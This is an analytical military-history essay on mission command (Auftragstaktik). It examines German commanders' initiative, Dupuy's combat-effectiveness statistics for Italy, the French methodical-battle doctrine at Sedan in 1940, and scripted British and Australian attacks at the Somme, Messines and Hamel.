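Sonnenberger concludes that every decision he examined was a professional judgement, with no sign of caprice or personal ambition. He thinks the generals' initiative partly made up for a poor command structure and bad communications. This is fair to the generals, although some of the evidence comes from Kluck himself. But it also strengthens the case against relying on initiative. If a few reckless men like Steinmetz had been at fault, Moltke could have dismissed them, but competent men with good reasons produced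 the gap at the Marne.

### What separated useful departures from harmful ones?

Neither correct judgment of the enemy nor obedience explains why some commanders did harm and others did not. Friedrich Karl, Kameke and Alvensleben all attacked much larger forces than they expected, but only Kameke has a poor reputation for it. Rupprecht did harm by attacking when he had been left free to do so, and Bonin by waiting for orders he didn't need.

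Initiative was more likely to do harm when other units were relying on the general to be where the plan put him. Steinmetz took roads that another army needed, and the Guard attacked without the Saxons it depended on for success. Kluck was covering the flank of the entire German advance. By contrast, Friedrich Karl's extended march at St Privat and Alvensleben's attack at Mars-la-Tour helped the armies around them without taking away anything those armies were counting on.

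It also mattered whether the news travelled fast enough for others to adjust. Friedrich Karl's attack at Königgrätz depended on his neighbour more than any of the other cases did, and it worked because Moltke had the night to respond. Kluck also reported his decision of 3 September, but by the time the younger Moltke's answer arrived, the French were about to attack. Under the German rule on departing from orders, a subordinate asks what his superior would have ordered had he known the facts. He is not required to ask how his decision will affect neighbouring forces, and that effect was the problem at the Marne.

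A general can consider both points before he acts, without knowing how the battle will end. Doing so would have stopped Steinmetz on the road to Saarbrücken, and should have made Kluck hesitate at the Marne. It would probably also have stopped François at Tannenberg, where Ludendorff could reach him and a neighbouring corps was waiting for his help. François ignored both Ludendorff and the corps, and completed the encirclement. A few generals will be right to break almost any such rule, but a general's confidence doesn't show that he is one of them, since Steinmetz was as sure of himself as François was.

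## Does Auftragstaktik explain German fighting performance in the world wars?

Many soldiers and historians believe that the German army of the two world wars fought better, man for man, than the armies that beat it. Admirers of mission command often credit Auftragstaktik. But even if German units did fight better, their training, their defensive positions or their soldiers' fear of their own courts martial could also explain it.

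### How Trevor Dupuy measured fighting quality

The retired American colonel Trevor Dupuy made the best-known attempt to quantify German fighting quality. His research organization, HERO, collected data on battles, most of them fought by divisions, and he analyzed them with a mathematical model. In 1971 HERO first published its data on the Italian campaign of 1943–44, and most of the argument has been about those battles.

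The model gives every weapon a score for lethality, adds up the scores on each side, and adjusts the totals for terrain, posture (attacking or defending, and how well dug in) and other circumstances. The ratio of the two totals is the expected result. A separate formula scores the actual result from the casualties each side inflicted, the ground it gained or held, and how far it accomplished its mission. Dupuy called the difference between the expected and actual results the combat effectiveness value, or CEV, and attributed it to the quality of the troops.

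Suppose Dupuy's model rates a German force at 80 and its American opponents at 100. If the battle ends in a draw, the Germans have fought as if their rating were 100, so their combat effectiveness value (CEV) is 100/80, or 1.25. Dupuy's figure for the Germans against the Americans and British in Italy was 1.2 to 1.3, hence the claim that they were 20 to 30 per cent better.

Dupuy also claimed that German soldiers inflicted casualties at about a 50 per cent higher rate than they suffered them, whether attacking or defending, winning or losing. That figure covers casualties alone, before the model's adjustments. It became famous when the British journalist Max Hastings quoted it in the *Washington Post* in 1985. Christopher Lawrence, who began working for Dupuy in 1987 and now runs The Dupuy Institute, recalls in *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* that a number of U.S. Army officers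 attacked Dupuy over it personally and professionally. Lawrence therefore knows the dispute well but isn't neutral.

The CEV is a residual, so it includes the effect of anything the model omits or gets wrong, such as morale, leadership, supply and mistakes in counting guns. Even an accurate CEV of 1.25 would therefore not show that command was the reason for the German advantage.

### Was the German advantage real?

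John Sloan Brown (1986), in *Colonel Trevor N. Dupuy and the Mythos of Wehrmacht Superiority*, objected to both Dupuy's sample and his method. He thought Dupuy had compared ordinary American divisions with too many of Germany's best. The sample does look unrepresentative. According to the Swedish researcher Niklas Zetterling (1997), in *CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943*, almost all the German divisions in southern Italy in September and October 1943 were mechanized or parachute divisions, while most German infantry walked to battle and moved its guns by horse. But Zetterling warned against making too much of this, because many of those divisions were new or had been rebuilt after the defeats at Stalingrad and in Tunisia.

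The method depends on judgement in two places. One is the score for accomplishing a mission, which depends partly on whether the mission was possible. The American 36th Infantry Division, for example, failed to cross the Rapido river in January 1944, but Zetterling doubted that any division could have done what its superiors asked. The other is the set of multipliers for defensive posture, which Dupuy's team apparently chose by professional judgement. If they set the defender's bonus too high, the model overestimated how well the Germans, who were usually defending, should have done, and so underrated their quality.

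Zetterling also found an error in the data. HERO had credited the 16th Panzer Division at Salerno with a hundred heavy guns and rocket launchers from outside the division, the equivalent of more than five battalions. German records showed only one such independent battalion south of Rome at the time of the landings. The researchers seem to have assumed that every German corps and army had its own artillery, but these headquarters had artillery staffs but no guns. The mistake roughly doubled HERO's figures for German artillery in all the September and October engagements that Zetterling checked.

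The correction raises the estimate of German effectiveness. If 20 of the 80 points in the example came from artillery, and half the guns were absent, the true German rating is 70 and the CEV rises to 1.43. Zetterling's own estimate for Italy in 1943 was 1.4 to 1.5.

Lawrence (1997), in *Response To "CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943"*, accepted Zetterling's corrections but pointed out an error in the other direction. The Germans, unlike the Americans and British, did not report lightly wounded men whom the divisional aid station treated and sent back to duty. German reports usually list three or four wounded for each man killed, against four or five in Allied reports. Lawrence therefore estimated that German reports undercount casualties by 17 to 20 per cent and that HERO should have added 20 to 25 per cent to make them comparable with Allied reports, which it never did.

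The Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based on Casualty Effectiveness in Italy 1943-1944* (2019) leaves out most of the model and compares losses directly in 137 engagements. In the table below, the force ratio is the attacker's strength divided by the defender's, and the loss ratio is the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's.

| Attacker | Engagements | Force ratio (average) | Loss ratio (average) | Force ratio (totals) | Loss ratio (totals) |
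|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70 | 1.80 | 2.41 | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| British | 49 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 2.58 | 1.63 |
| German | 18 | 1.44 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 0.84 |

The averages weight every engagement equally, so a few lopsided fights distort them. In one of the Rapido operations the Americans lost 48 men for every German lost, which by itself adds about 0.7 to the American average. The totals, which add up all the men and losses before the ratios are calculated, are a better guide. By the totals, the American attackers' loss ratio was about 26 per cent worse than the German attackers', which Lawrence takes as support for Dupuy's figure of 20 to 30 per cent.

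But he doesn't say there whether he had corrected the German casualty reports. If he had not, adding 20 to 25 per cent to German losses lowers the American ratio to between 0.85 and 0.88 and raises the German one to between 1.01 and 1.05, which puts the Americans ahead. The Germans attacked with less numerical superiority, which counts in their favour, but working out how much means going back to a model and its multipliers.

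Readers of the post raised other problems. Allied troops often attacked uphill against prepared positions, and they carried out landings and river crossings that had no German equivalent in Italy. One reader thought the Germans were quicker to abandon a costly attack. Lawrence agreed that they sometimes were, and gave the example of two panzer divisions that called off attacks in the first two days at Kursk in July 1943. This may be partly a matter of command, since a division that is allowed to break off a hopeless attack will lose fewer men than one that has to continue. But the Germans in Italy were also fighting a delaying action, and had less reason to lose men over any particular hill.

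The Germans probably had an advantage in Italy, since most of the known errors make it look smaller, but the casualty correction makes its size very uncertain. Dupuy's findings about the Red Army and the British caused much less argument.

### Van Creveld's explanation

Dupuy's own book, *A Genius for War* (1977), gave most of the credit to the German General Staff, which he thought had found a way to produce competent officers generation after generation. The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld offered a broader explanation in *Fighting Power* (1982), which compares the German and American armies in the Second World War. He used Dupuy's figures as evidence that the Germans had fought better, so that premise has the same weaknesses as the figures.

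Van Creveld thought that the German army was organized around the needs of men in combat, and the American army around the efficient management of men and materiel. His clearest example is how they treated replacements. A German division drew its recruits from a home district. They travelled to the front together and usually finished their training in the division's own replacement battalion before entering the line. The Americans sent men forward one at a time through a chain of depots, so a new rifleman might join his squad at night, under fire, among people who didn't know his name.

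German regimental commanders had a say in choosing officer candidates, and officers expected brief orders that left the method to them. In van Creveld's account, this latitude worked because the officers had long training and the soldiers knew each other. An American division that adopted German-style orders but kept its replacement depots would have given the same latitude to lieutenants who had just met their platoons.

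Van Creveld's explanation is plausible but difficult to test. The Germans did all these things at once, so a comparison of two armies cannot separate the effect of short orders from that of the replacement system. The armies also differed in ways that had little to do with organization. Manpower figures for Normandy are weak evidence for van Creveld's picture of an American army heavy with administrators. Zetterling calculated that the Americans had about 45,000 men ashore for every division in late July 1944, while the German Seventh Army had about 14,400 per division in June. But the American figure covers everyone ashore, the German figure covers one army, and many of the extra Americans served in tank, artillery and supply units that gave the divisions their firepower.

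### How often did German officers act independently?

For a long time nobody had checked how German units gave orders in practice. Sigg studied three divisions on the Eastern Front (the 385th Infantry, the 10th and the elite Grossdeutschland) and surveyed earlier wars more briefly. He found that acting without consulting a superior was the exception in tactical fighting. This fits the 1944 training document that put departure from orders at 5 per cent.

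Sigg's explanation is that the problem had become less common. Radio had improved and commanders led from the front, so a regimental commander was often close enough to tell a battalion what to do. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* reports that some German officers had predicted this between the wars. They valued independence but asked whether an army with good radios still needed so much of it.

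In *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik* ("What every officer should know about mission tactics"), a review of the Swedish edition of Sigg's book, Jan Ångström (2025) calls Auftragstaktik an emergency solution for seizing fleeting opportunities. Normally the German army planned its battles systematically and commanded them through the hierarchy. Rickard, writing in the *Canadian Army Journal*, also thinks that historians overrate decentralized decisions as an explanation of German performance, in defeat as well as victory. He notes that the army's main command manual of 1933 didn't contain the word *Auftragstaktik*, and that Germans usually spoke of the independence of subordinate commanders. This point about terminology is weaker, since an army can practise something under another name.

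The 5 per cent figure counts departures from orders, not choices made within them, so an army could follow its orders 95 per cent of the time and still practise a great deal of mission command. Sigg's finding that superiors supervised subordinates closely is stronger evidence, because close supervision leaves subordinates little room to choose their methods.

Stahel adds that Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive in 1942 and 1943. A battalion in a trench line has neighbours on both sides and a fixed piece of ground to hold, so its commander has few chances to use initiative. The result might well be different for a panzer division in the summer of 1941. But Dupuy's case rests mainly on the record of the Germans in Italy, who were also mostly defending. If defenders had little independence, Auftragstaktik is a poor explanation for a German advantage in defensive battles.

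Sigg found far more independence among senior officers, much of it harmful. They went beyond their orders, and sometimes against the intent behind them. He blamed ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher headquarters and a habit of overestimating what an attack could achieve, which he found in every operation he examined. He also suspected a special "tank mentality". Stahel, who has studied the panzer generals, thinks this is broadly right, but points out that most German generals came from other branches and that aggressiveness was common throughout the army.

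These generals often succeeded, most famously in France in 1940, but success alone does not make their disobedience evidence for Auftragstaktik. Ångström praises Sigg for judging whether an action was Auftragstaktik separately from whether it succeeded. If a historian calls independent action Auftragstaktik when it succeeds and insubordination when it fails, Auftragstaktik will always appear to work. Sigg's approach also lets him count the harm Auftragstaktik did, such as needless casualties or delays to a larger attack.

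### The First World War after the Marne

Trench warfare took away much of the freedom that generals had in 1914. Continuous lines left no flanks to march around, and telephones connected headquarters with the front until shellfire cut the wires. When the British and French attacked on the Somme in July 1916, General Fritz von Below forbade his men to give up any position voluntarily. His battalion commanders were not allowed to pull back a few hundred metres to escape the shelling, even when they saw that staying would destroy their units.

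In December 1916 the army adopted a more flexible defence. Its new instructions thinned out the front line, let the troops there move to avoid shelling, and relied on counterattacks by units held further back. The commander of a front-line battalion gained considerable authority over the fighting in his sector, which resembles Auftragstaktik. But such a defence also needs artillery, reserves and neighbouring battalions to act together within minutes, and the British historian Tony Cowan, whose study of these tactics Stahel cites, argues that the demands of trench warfare reduced Auftragstaktik from 1917 onwards. Both can be true, since a battalion commander may gain authority over his own counterattack while his general loses much of his freedom to run the battle.

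The stormtroops are the best evidence that Auftragstaktik helped the Germans fight well. From 1915 a German assault unit under Captain Willy Rohr experimented with small groups that carried their own light machine guns, grenades, flamethrowers and mortars. The groups moved from cover to cover under their own leaders instead of advancing in a line at a fixed pace. The army trained other units in these methods, and on 21 March 1918 its assault troops broke through the British front near Saint-Quentin. They pushed on wherever they found a gap and left strongpoints to the units behind them. No headquarters could have directed them, because most of the attack took place in thick fog.

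The stormtroops used initiative, but they also depended on rehearsal and detailed central planning. They rehearsed their attacks, often on full-size copies of the enemy's trenches, and in March 1918 they followed a centrally planned bombardment timed to the minute. They were also a selected minority, younger and fitter than the average German infantryman. Their success shows how much good squad leaders can achieve when they are carefully trained and then given latitude, but it isn't evidence that the whole army commanded this way.

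### Hitler's interventions

Hitler took personal command of the army on 19 December 1941, three days after forbidding retreat in front of Moscow. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, who commanded the army group there, sometimes enforced the order rigidly and sometimes allowed retreats on his own authority, so Hitler's order did not wholly decide what happened at the front. Hitler's control tightened as the war went on. In March 1944 he began to designate towns as "fortified places", whose garrisons had to let themselves be surrounded and fight on. Several of these garrisons were lost when the Red Army attacked in Belorussia that June. In January 1945 he ordered commanders down to division level to report every planned operational move early enough for him to countermand it. This was close to the reverse of the old Prussian rule that a superior should order no more than he had to.

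If Auftragstaktik was the main source of German quality, that quality should have fallen as Hitler removed the freedom to use it. According to Lawrence, German units were less effective by the Ardennes offensive in December 1944. But by then they had also lost most of their trained officers, fuel and air cover, and any of these losses could explain the decline. The Italian data are better evidence, because if the Germans did fight 20 to 30 per cent better in 1943 and 1944, they did so after two years of Hitler's interference. Either his orders did not reach the battalions, which is possible, or something else kept those units effective.

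### Other explanations

The advantage of defending cannot fully explain German performance, since Dupuy and Lawrence both found that the Germans also did well when attacking. In the Italian data, though, this finding rests on only 18 German attacks. Using his corrected figures, Zetterling found that German combat effectiveness values tended to be higher in attack than in defence, but he considered this a hypothesis that needed more engagements to confirm.

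The Germans must have benefited early on from their opponents' inexperience. The American 36th Division, for example, had never been in combat before it landed at Salerno. Measuring this effect would require following individual divisions from their first battle onwards, which Lawrence says his institute has never had the budget to do. The German divisions also kept changing, so an American unit that seems to improve may be meeting weaker opponents.

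Terror may explain why German soldiers kept fighting in hopeless positions, but it explains little about how well they fought. German military courts had at least 15,000 soldiers executed in the Second World War. In the First World War the German army executed only 48, while the British army executed more than 300. If German units were also better than their enemies in the First World War, fear of execution was not the reason.

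Scholars disagree about what held German units together. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz interviewed German prisoners and concluded in 1948 that soldiers had fought on mainly out of loyalty to the small group around them. The historian Omer Bartov replied that losses on the Eastern Front were so high that few such groups can have survived for long, and he put more weight on brutal discipline and Nazi ideology. The rebuilt divisions in Italy do not fully fit either account. Many of their men had not been together long, but they fought well, perhaps because experienced officers and sergeants had trained them.

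Training seems the strongest of these explanations and the hardest to separate from Auftragstaktik. The German army taught its sergeants and lieutenants to take over from the man above them, and a soldier who can do his superior's job needs fewer instructions. Success in the field may therefore seem to come from short orders even when it came from years of training. Loss ratios can also differ greatly between armies for reasons unrelated to Auftragstaktik. Neither the British nor the Americans practised it, yet in the Italian totals the British attackers' loss ratio was about 50 per cent worse than the Americans'. That gap is larger than the one between the Americans and the Germans.

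Auftragstaktik probably helped most where well-trained junior leaders were out of touch with their superiors and the fighting moved quickly. Germany had fewer such leaders every year, partly because of how they led. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the 20th Panzer Division reported that its infantry brigades had lost half their officers.

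## Why did the French army's methodical battle fail in 1940?

The French army's defeat in 1940 is the usual example of the danger of detailed orders. The army's doctrine was the methodical battle (*bataille conduite*, or "conducted battle"), in which senior headquarters set the objectives, timing and artillery fire, and the infantry kept pace with the guns. The Germans attacked on 10 May, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan three days later, and had beaten France by late June.

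### A doctrine for an army of reservists

French infantry attacked in masses in August 1914, often without reconnaissance or artillery support, and lost enormous numbers of men. In 1917 another bloody offensive set off mutinies. Philippe Pétain, who took command that May, wanted to rely mainly on firepower, and after the war he wrote that view into the army's 1921 instructions for large formations. Passmore (2026), in *Au contact*, links Pétain's preference for top-down command to the management theorists Henri Fayol and Frederick Taylor, who wanted workers to perform limited tasks automatically on orders from above.

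Under the 1921 instructions, an attack went forward in short bounds. The artillery shelled the first objective, and the infantry and its tanks occupied it and halted at a phase line, a line on the map that no unit crossed until told to. The guns then shifted their fire to the next objective, or moved up if the infantry had reached the limit of their range. In defence, the front had to stay continuous. If the enemy broke in, nearby units sealed the breach (*colmater*) before any counterattack.

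Corps and armies controlled much of the artillery so they could mass it. According to Weapons and Warfare, a website that reposts passages from military histories, even the tank division the army wrote a manual for in 1939 was to have only two artillery battalions of its own. Most of its fire would come from guns its commander did not control.

The doctrine also suited the soldiers. Parliament cut conscript service from two years in 1921 to one year in 1928, and the army expected reservists to make up about 85 per cent of its officers and sergeants on mobilization. Passmore reports that in 1925 five of the eight senior corps commanders the army consulted thought reserve sergeants incapable of leading even a combat group, the small team around a light machine gun. Such men needed simple tasks and close direction, and Samuels accepts that this is true of badly trained troops in general. Eugenia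 Kiesling, in *Arming Against Hitler* (1996), argues that French generals built a doctrine their reservists could carry out and then persuaded themselves that it was also the best one.

But many French officers disliked the 1921 text, and the army revised it in 1936. The new version still called for methodical preparation against a solid front. Where the enemy was less well established, it stated that "sudden and brutal action is more important than minute preparation". A German force that had just crossed a river without its tanks fitted that description.

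### Where the hours went

A battalion commander who needed more fire than his own supporting guns could give asked his regiment, which asked the division. If the division's guns were not enough, it asked the corps, and the answer came back through the same headquarters. This could work well on a quiet front, because the gunners had measured the ground beforehand and needed only a telephone call. A counterattack took much longer to organize. Officers had to find the reserves, choose a start line and fit the tanks and infantry to an artillery plan, and each headquarters had to write its own orders based on those it received.

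The methodical battle relied on telephone wire. The French army spent only 0.15 per cent of its budget on communications equipment, according to Small Wars Journal, and when bombs or retreating vehicles cut the wires, officers had to carry messages along crowded roads. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* reports that Erwin Rommel's men first crossed the Meuse at Houx, downstream from Sedan, before midnight on 12 May. The French corps commander heard nothing until seven the next morning, and General Corap, the army commander, did not know how serious the crossing was until that evening.

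Some generals foresaw the problem. During the winter, General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, ordered commanders to get his approval for their patrol raid plans. General Gaston Prételat objected that this stifled initiative and asked to submit several scenarios in advance, so that local commanders could respond before the Germans took countermeasures.

### The 55th Division at Sedan

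General Charles Huntziger's Second Army was responsible for Sedan. He assigned the sector to the 55th Infantry Division, a "B" division of older reservists, and as late as 7 May he said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there. Two of Heinz Guderian's three panzer divisions reached the Meuse on 12 May, and the third arrived the next day. The French corps commander, General Grandsard, rationed his shells because he thought the Germans would need several days to bring up their artillery and ammunition. The Germans used bombers in place of the missing artillery.

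The German infantry crossed in rubber boats at about four in the afternoon of 13 May. (German clocks ran an hour ahead of French ones, so accounts may differ on times.) A sergeant named Rubarth led eleven men, without tanks, through the bunkers near Wadelincourt. By evening he had lost six of them and reached the high ground above the village, as Weapons and Warfare recounts. Lieutenant Colonel Hermann Balck's regiment, also without tanks, crossed west of the town, and he kept his exhausted men moving until they held the heights to the south.

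Soon after six, someone told Huntziger that forty Germans had crossed the river. He replied that this would mean forty prisoners. At about the same time, French gunners and infantry near the village of Bulson fled because they mistakenly believed German tanks were nearby.

At seven in the evening, General Lafontaine of the 55th Division had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks available for a counterattack, but he did not order it until nine hours later. Weapons and Warfare attributes the delay to his schooling in careful, combined preparation, poor communications, and roads full of retreating soldiers that slowed his tanks to a crawl. During the night, Lafontaine also set out for corps headquarters to collect his orders in person, but turned back before reaching it. Meanwhile, the Germans finished a bridge and began moving tanks across.

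The French tanks attacked early on 14 May and gained ground until German tanks arrived in strength. Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site, says the 7th Tank Battalion withdrew after two hours with heavy losses. The 55th Division then stopped fighting as a unit. Its neighbour, the 71st, largely fell apart that day, after its commander moved his command post back and lost touch with his men.

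Grandsard had already released the troops, so at seven in the evening the decision lay with a commander close to the fighting. An order written for that night's situation would have sent the infantry forward at once with whatever tanks had arrived. The attack might have failed, since many of the infantrymen were badly shaken, but it would have met tired German riflemen with no tanks.

### Flavigny's tanks

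The French had a second and better chance on the afternoon of 14 May. General Flavigny was bringing up a corps from the south with about three hundred tanks, including the heavy Char B, which most German guns could not penetrate. The table describes his two attempts to attack, according to another account on Weapons and Warfare, apparently taken from the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's book on the campaign.

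| Step | 14 May | 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| A superior demands an attack | 05:00, Flavigny to General Brocard of the 3rd Armored Division | 07:15, Georges to Huntziger |
| The order reaches the next headquarters | 08:00–09:00, Brocard's staff | 08:30, Flavigny |
| Subordinates receive instructions | 11:00–13:00 | From 10:00 |
| Planned start | 12:00, then 14:00 | 14:00, then 16:00, then 18:30 |
| Result | Ready at 17:30, then cancelled | Cancelled at 18:15 |

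Brocard wanted a day's delay because he needed nine to twelve hours to refuel, march and refuel again. The Char B could run for only about two hours in difficult country before needing fuel, since its designers expected it to advance at the pace of infantry. His division had existed for less than two months and was short of fuel carriers and radios.

By the time the French tanks were ready, the delay had given them their best chance to attack. Guderian had turned two of his divisions west, and the third had not yet arrived. Only one infantry regiment, Grossdeutschland, guarded the bridgehead against attack from the south, and the tank crews that had gone west reported that they had no fuel or ammunition. But Flavigny had heard repeated stories of disaster from fleeing soldiers, so he called off the attack and spread his tanks along twenty kilometres of front, in groups of one heavy and two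 light, to block the roads.

Huntziger had ordered him to seal the breach first and then counterattack, the standard French sequence. He had to spread his tanks out to seal the breach and then mass them to attack. On the 15th his officers could not always find the tanks they had dispersed the day before. Two companies that never heard of the second cancellation attacked alone, took many hits, lost two tanks, and turned back when their commanders saw that nobody was following.

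Flavigny cancelled the attack on his own authority, although Georges and Huntziger were demanding speed. Georges was furious when he learned that it had not taken place. Tight central control therefore does not explain this failure well. Giving Flavigny more latitude would not have helped, because both his orders and his training required him to restore the line before anything else.

### Guderian and the orders to halt

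Guderian's crossing was closely scripted. He later wrote that his staff had so little time that it reused the orders from a map exercise with the date and hour changed. The latitude came after the crossing. On 14 May he asked Major Walther Wenck of the 1st Panzer Division whether the whole division should turn west or leave a flank guard behind. Wenck answered with one of Guderian's own sayings, to hit with a fist and not with spread fingers, and Guderian ordered the whole division west.

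Guderian's superior, Ewald von Kleist, had at first opposed the turn because it exposed the southern flank. On the night of 15 May, Weapons and Warfare reports, Kleist tried to stop Guderian until the bridgehead was secure, but gave way after a heated argument. On 17 May Kleist reprimanded him for ignoring orders, and Guderian asked to be relieved. Another general, Wilhelm List, kept him in post and allowed a "reconnaissance in force", provided that the corps headquarters stayed where it was. Guderian left it there and drove on. According to his memoir, he ran a telephone cable back from his forward post so that the high command's listening units could not hear his orders. His troops reached the Channel coast on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

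Under the German rule on departing from orders, Guderian had a weak case. Nothing had cut him off from Kleist, and no sudden change prevented him from waiting for an answer. He could argue that speed served the campaign's purpose of reaching the Channel, and that the threat his superiors worried about did not appear. But the threat existed on 14 May, and Guderian did not know about it. According to the account of Flavigny's attack, he would hardly have broken out so early had he guessed that French forces were gathering behind the hills. Passmore cites Sigg's view that the word *Auftragstaktik* often covered disobedience by generals like Guderian in a power struggle with the high command.

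The Germans were also lucky before anyone disobeyed orders. On the way to Sedan, Kleist's tanks and trucks sat in enormous traffic jams in the Ardennes forest. Allied bombers could have done great damage there, but the Allies had concentrated their aircraft further north. On 13 May the commander of the British air force in France rested his crews after heavy losses. The next day he sent 71 bombers against the bridges at Sedan, and only 41 returned.

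### Gembloux and the missing reserve

On 14 and 15 May, while Flavigny hesitated, the French First Army kept two panzer divisions from breaking through at Gembloux, on an open Belgian plain well suited to tanks. About a third of the German tanks were out of action by the end. Gunsburg argues in *The Battle of Gembloux, 14–15 May 1940* that the fighting exposed weaknesses in the German method which French doctrine had set out to exploit. According to Intersec (2024), he considers the battle a fair test of whether the French army of May 1940 could withstand a Blitzkrieg. The First Army had to retreat only because the front had collapsed on the Meuse.

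Gembloux shows that troops trained in the methodical battle could beat a tank attack, at least when they held a continuous line with their artillery behind them. The French had better divisions there than at Sedan, and the Germans attacked where the French expected. The battle is weaker evidence of how the same troops would have fought after a breakthrough, when plans made in advance were useless.

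The French had few reserves to meet the German breakthrough at Sedan because General Maurice Gamelin, the supreme commander, had sent them elsewhere. His first plan, in September 1939, kept much of the Seventh Army in reserve near Reims, within reach of Sedan. In March 1940 he ordered it to Breda, in the Netherlands, at the far end of the line. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, writes that Gamelin wanted to add ten Dutch divisions to the Allied total. Georges complained that he was losing his reserve and warned that the main German attack might come in the centre, but Gamelin overruled him. When the attack came, the Seventh Army was about 240 kilometres from the main battle.

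### How much historians blame the doctrine

The American historian Robert Doughty gives doctrine the most weight. His early article *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* put each side at about 2,400 tanks. By that count, the French failed to mass their tanks because of mistaken ideas, not a lack of numbers. *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985) made the methodical battle central to the defeat, while *The Breaking Point* (1990), his study of Sedan, gave more credit to the German infantry. Kiesling sees the doctrine more as a symptom, because an army of hastily trained reservists could not have fought the German way even if its generals had wanted to. This argument is persuasive for Lafontaine's men, but less so for Flavigny's tank crews, who were eager to attack.

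In *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (first published in 1995), Frieser (2022) argues that Germany's leaders expected a war lasting years and did not plan a Blitzkrieg. He attributes the German victory to the independence of officers like Guderian, French slowness and a great deal of luck. He gives French doctrine a large share of the blame for the defeat at Sedan and a smaller share for the loss of the campaign as a whole.

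Shuster goes furthest the other way, arguing that Gamelin's plan had made the situation hopeless before the fighting began and that bad doctrine only made it worse. "Hopeless" seems too strong, given how thinly the Germans held the bridgehead on the afternoon of 14 May. But the French did not know that Guderian had turned west, and they would have found the gap only by attacking without knowing what was there. Passmore adds that historians should not generalize from the Meuse, where the best German units met some of the worst-trained French ones. Most French infantry divisions had served in the front-line posts of the Maginot Line that winter, but the "B" divisions at Sedan had not. Huntziger had told a member of parliament that they needed no special training.

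Gamelin's plan and the doctrine of methodical battle did more harm together than either would have done alone. An army that needs a day to mount a counterattack can survive a breakthrough if it has fresh divisions close enough to hold the enemy during that day. The Allies who later beat Germany also relied on massed artillery and careful preparation, but they had large reserves and far better radios. Gamelin's army made decisions slowly, and he had sent to the Netherlands the divisions that might have delayed the Germans long enough for it to respond.

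## When have tightly scripted operations succeeded?

The armies that beat Germany in 1918 often attacked by a timetable at least as strict as the French one of 1940. The British attack of 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme, also followed a strict timetable. The British suffered more than 57,000 casualties that day, including about 19,000 dead.

### The first day of the Somme

General Henry Rawlinson's Fourth Army shelled the German trenches for a week before the attack. His staff expected the shells to cut the barbed wire and kill most of the defenders. The infantry would then occupy each trench at a set time while the guns lifted their fire to the next. But Douglas Haig, the British commander-in-chief, had insisted on deeper objectives than Rawlinson wanted, and this spread some 1.5 million shells thinly. Many failed to explode, and most of the lighter ones were shrapnel, which did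 little harm to men in deep dugouts. When the guns lifted at half past seven, the surviving Germans along most of the front set up their machine guns before the British reached the wire.

From then on the timetable made matters worse. The shellfire moved on to objectives that nobody had reached, because the gunners, a few kilometres back, did not know what had happened. Some men of the 36th (Ulster) Division, by contrast, broke through so quickly that they had to lie in the open near the German second line until British shells stopped falling on it. At Beaumont-Hamel a division commander misread the situation and sent in his reserves, and the Newfoundland Regiment lost about 700 of its 800 men in half an hour.

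The historians Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson found that on the first day of the Somme, most of the leading British battalions crept out towards the German wire beforehand or rushed across, so their commanders had used some judgement. Popular accounts instead blame the losses on orders that made the infantry walk forward in lines. How the infantry crossed made little difference where the German machine guns were still firing. Further south, around Montauban, infantry with similar training took their objectives, helped by heavier and more accurate shelling, some of it French. The plan depended on the artillery having knocked out the German defences, and the British had no quick way to find out whether it had.

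### Messines and the creeping barrage

Over the following year the British kept the timetable but made the artillery far more effective. Their main tool was the creeping barrage, a line of bursting shells that moved across the battlefield just ahead of the infantry. The gunners added a hundred yards to their range at fixed intervals, often every three minutes. The infantry followed as closely as they could without walking into their own side's shells, to reach each trench before the defenders came up from their dugouts. A company that stopped for six minutes to deal with a machine gun fell two hundred yards further behind the barrage, which gave the Germans ahead of it time to recover.

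Initiative could not replace the barrage timetable. A platoon leader could see the machine gun in front of him, but he had no portable radio to tell the gunners about it. Even if he had reached them, a battery that slowed down for his platoon would have left a gap in the barrage in front of the next platoon. Thousands of infantrymen and the crews of hundreds of guns had to agree on a speed beforehand, an extreme case of the need for coordination that economists model. Initiative still mattered within the timetable, because the infantry had to deal with defenders the shells had missed.

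General Herbert Plumer's Second Army tightly scripted its attack on the ridge at Messines, in Belgium, on 7 June 1917, and planned to advance only about 3,000 yards. According to Weapons and Warfare, Plumer's 2,266 guns fired more than 3.5 million shells in the preliminary bombardment. That was over twice as many shells as at the Somme, on a shorter front. His troops practised on ground laid out like the German positions, and officers studied a large model of the ridge. Weapons and Warfare's *The Start of the Attack* describes how Plumer personally controlled everything from the barrage plan to the water supply. Engineers set off 19 enormous mines under the German front line, and the infantry took all their objectives within hours, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Battle of Messines*.

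The operation ran into trouble after its initial success. The History Learning Site gives 24,000 Allied casualties for the whole battle, which lasted until 14 June, and notes that the surviving German guns hit many men once they had found the range. British guns also shelled some of the Australians beyond the ridge because the batteries did not know exactly where those troops were. Haig wanted to push on at once, but Plumer asked for three days to move his artillery. Haig gave the next stage to another general, who did not attack until 31 July, and the Germans used the seven weeks to strengthen their defences.

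### Hamel, 4 July 1918

Lieutenant General John Monash, who commanded the Australian Corps, planned the capture of the village of Hamel in even more detail. On 30 June he held a conference of 250 officers that worked through 133 items in four and a half hours, according to The Strategist's *Hamel* (2018). Monash told Rawlinson that everyone who mattered had explained his plans there, and that each dispute had been settled on the spot with a "final unalterable decision". Monash was thus able to draw on what the infantry, gunners, airmen and tank crews knew, and then prevent anyone from changing the resulting plan.

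The rehearsals also had to rebuild the Australians' trust in tanks, which had failed them badly at Bullecourt in 1917. Some of the same battalions were to attack at Hamel. Monash sent the infantry by bus to spend a day with the tank crews. They attacked mock trenches together, with red flags marking machine guns, and the infantry and tank officers argued over tactics. In battle each tank took its orders from the infantry commander it was supporting.

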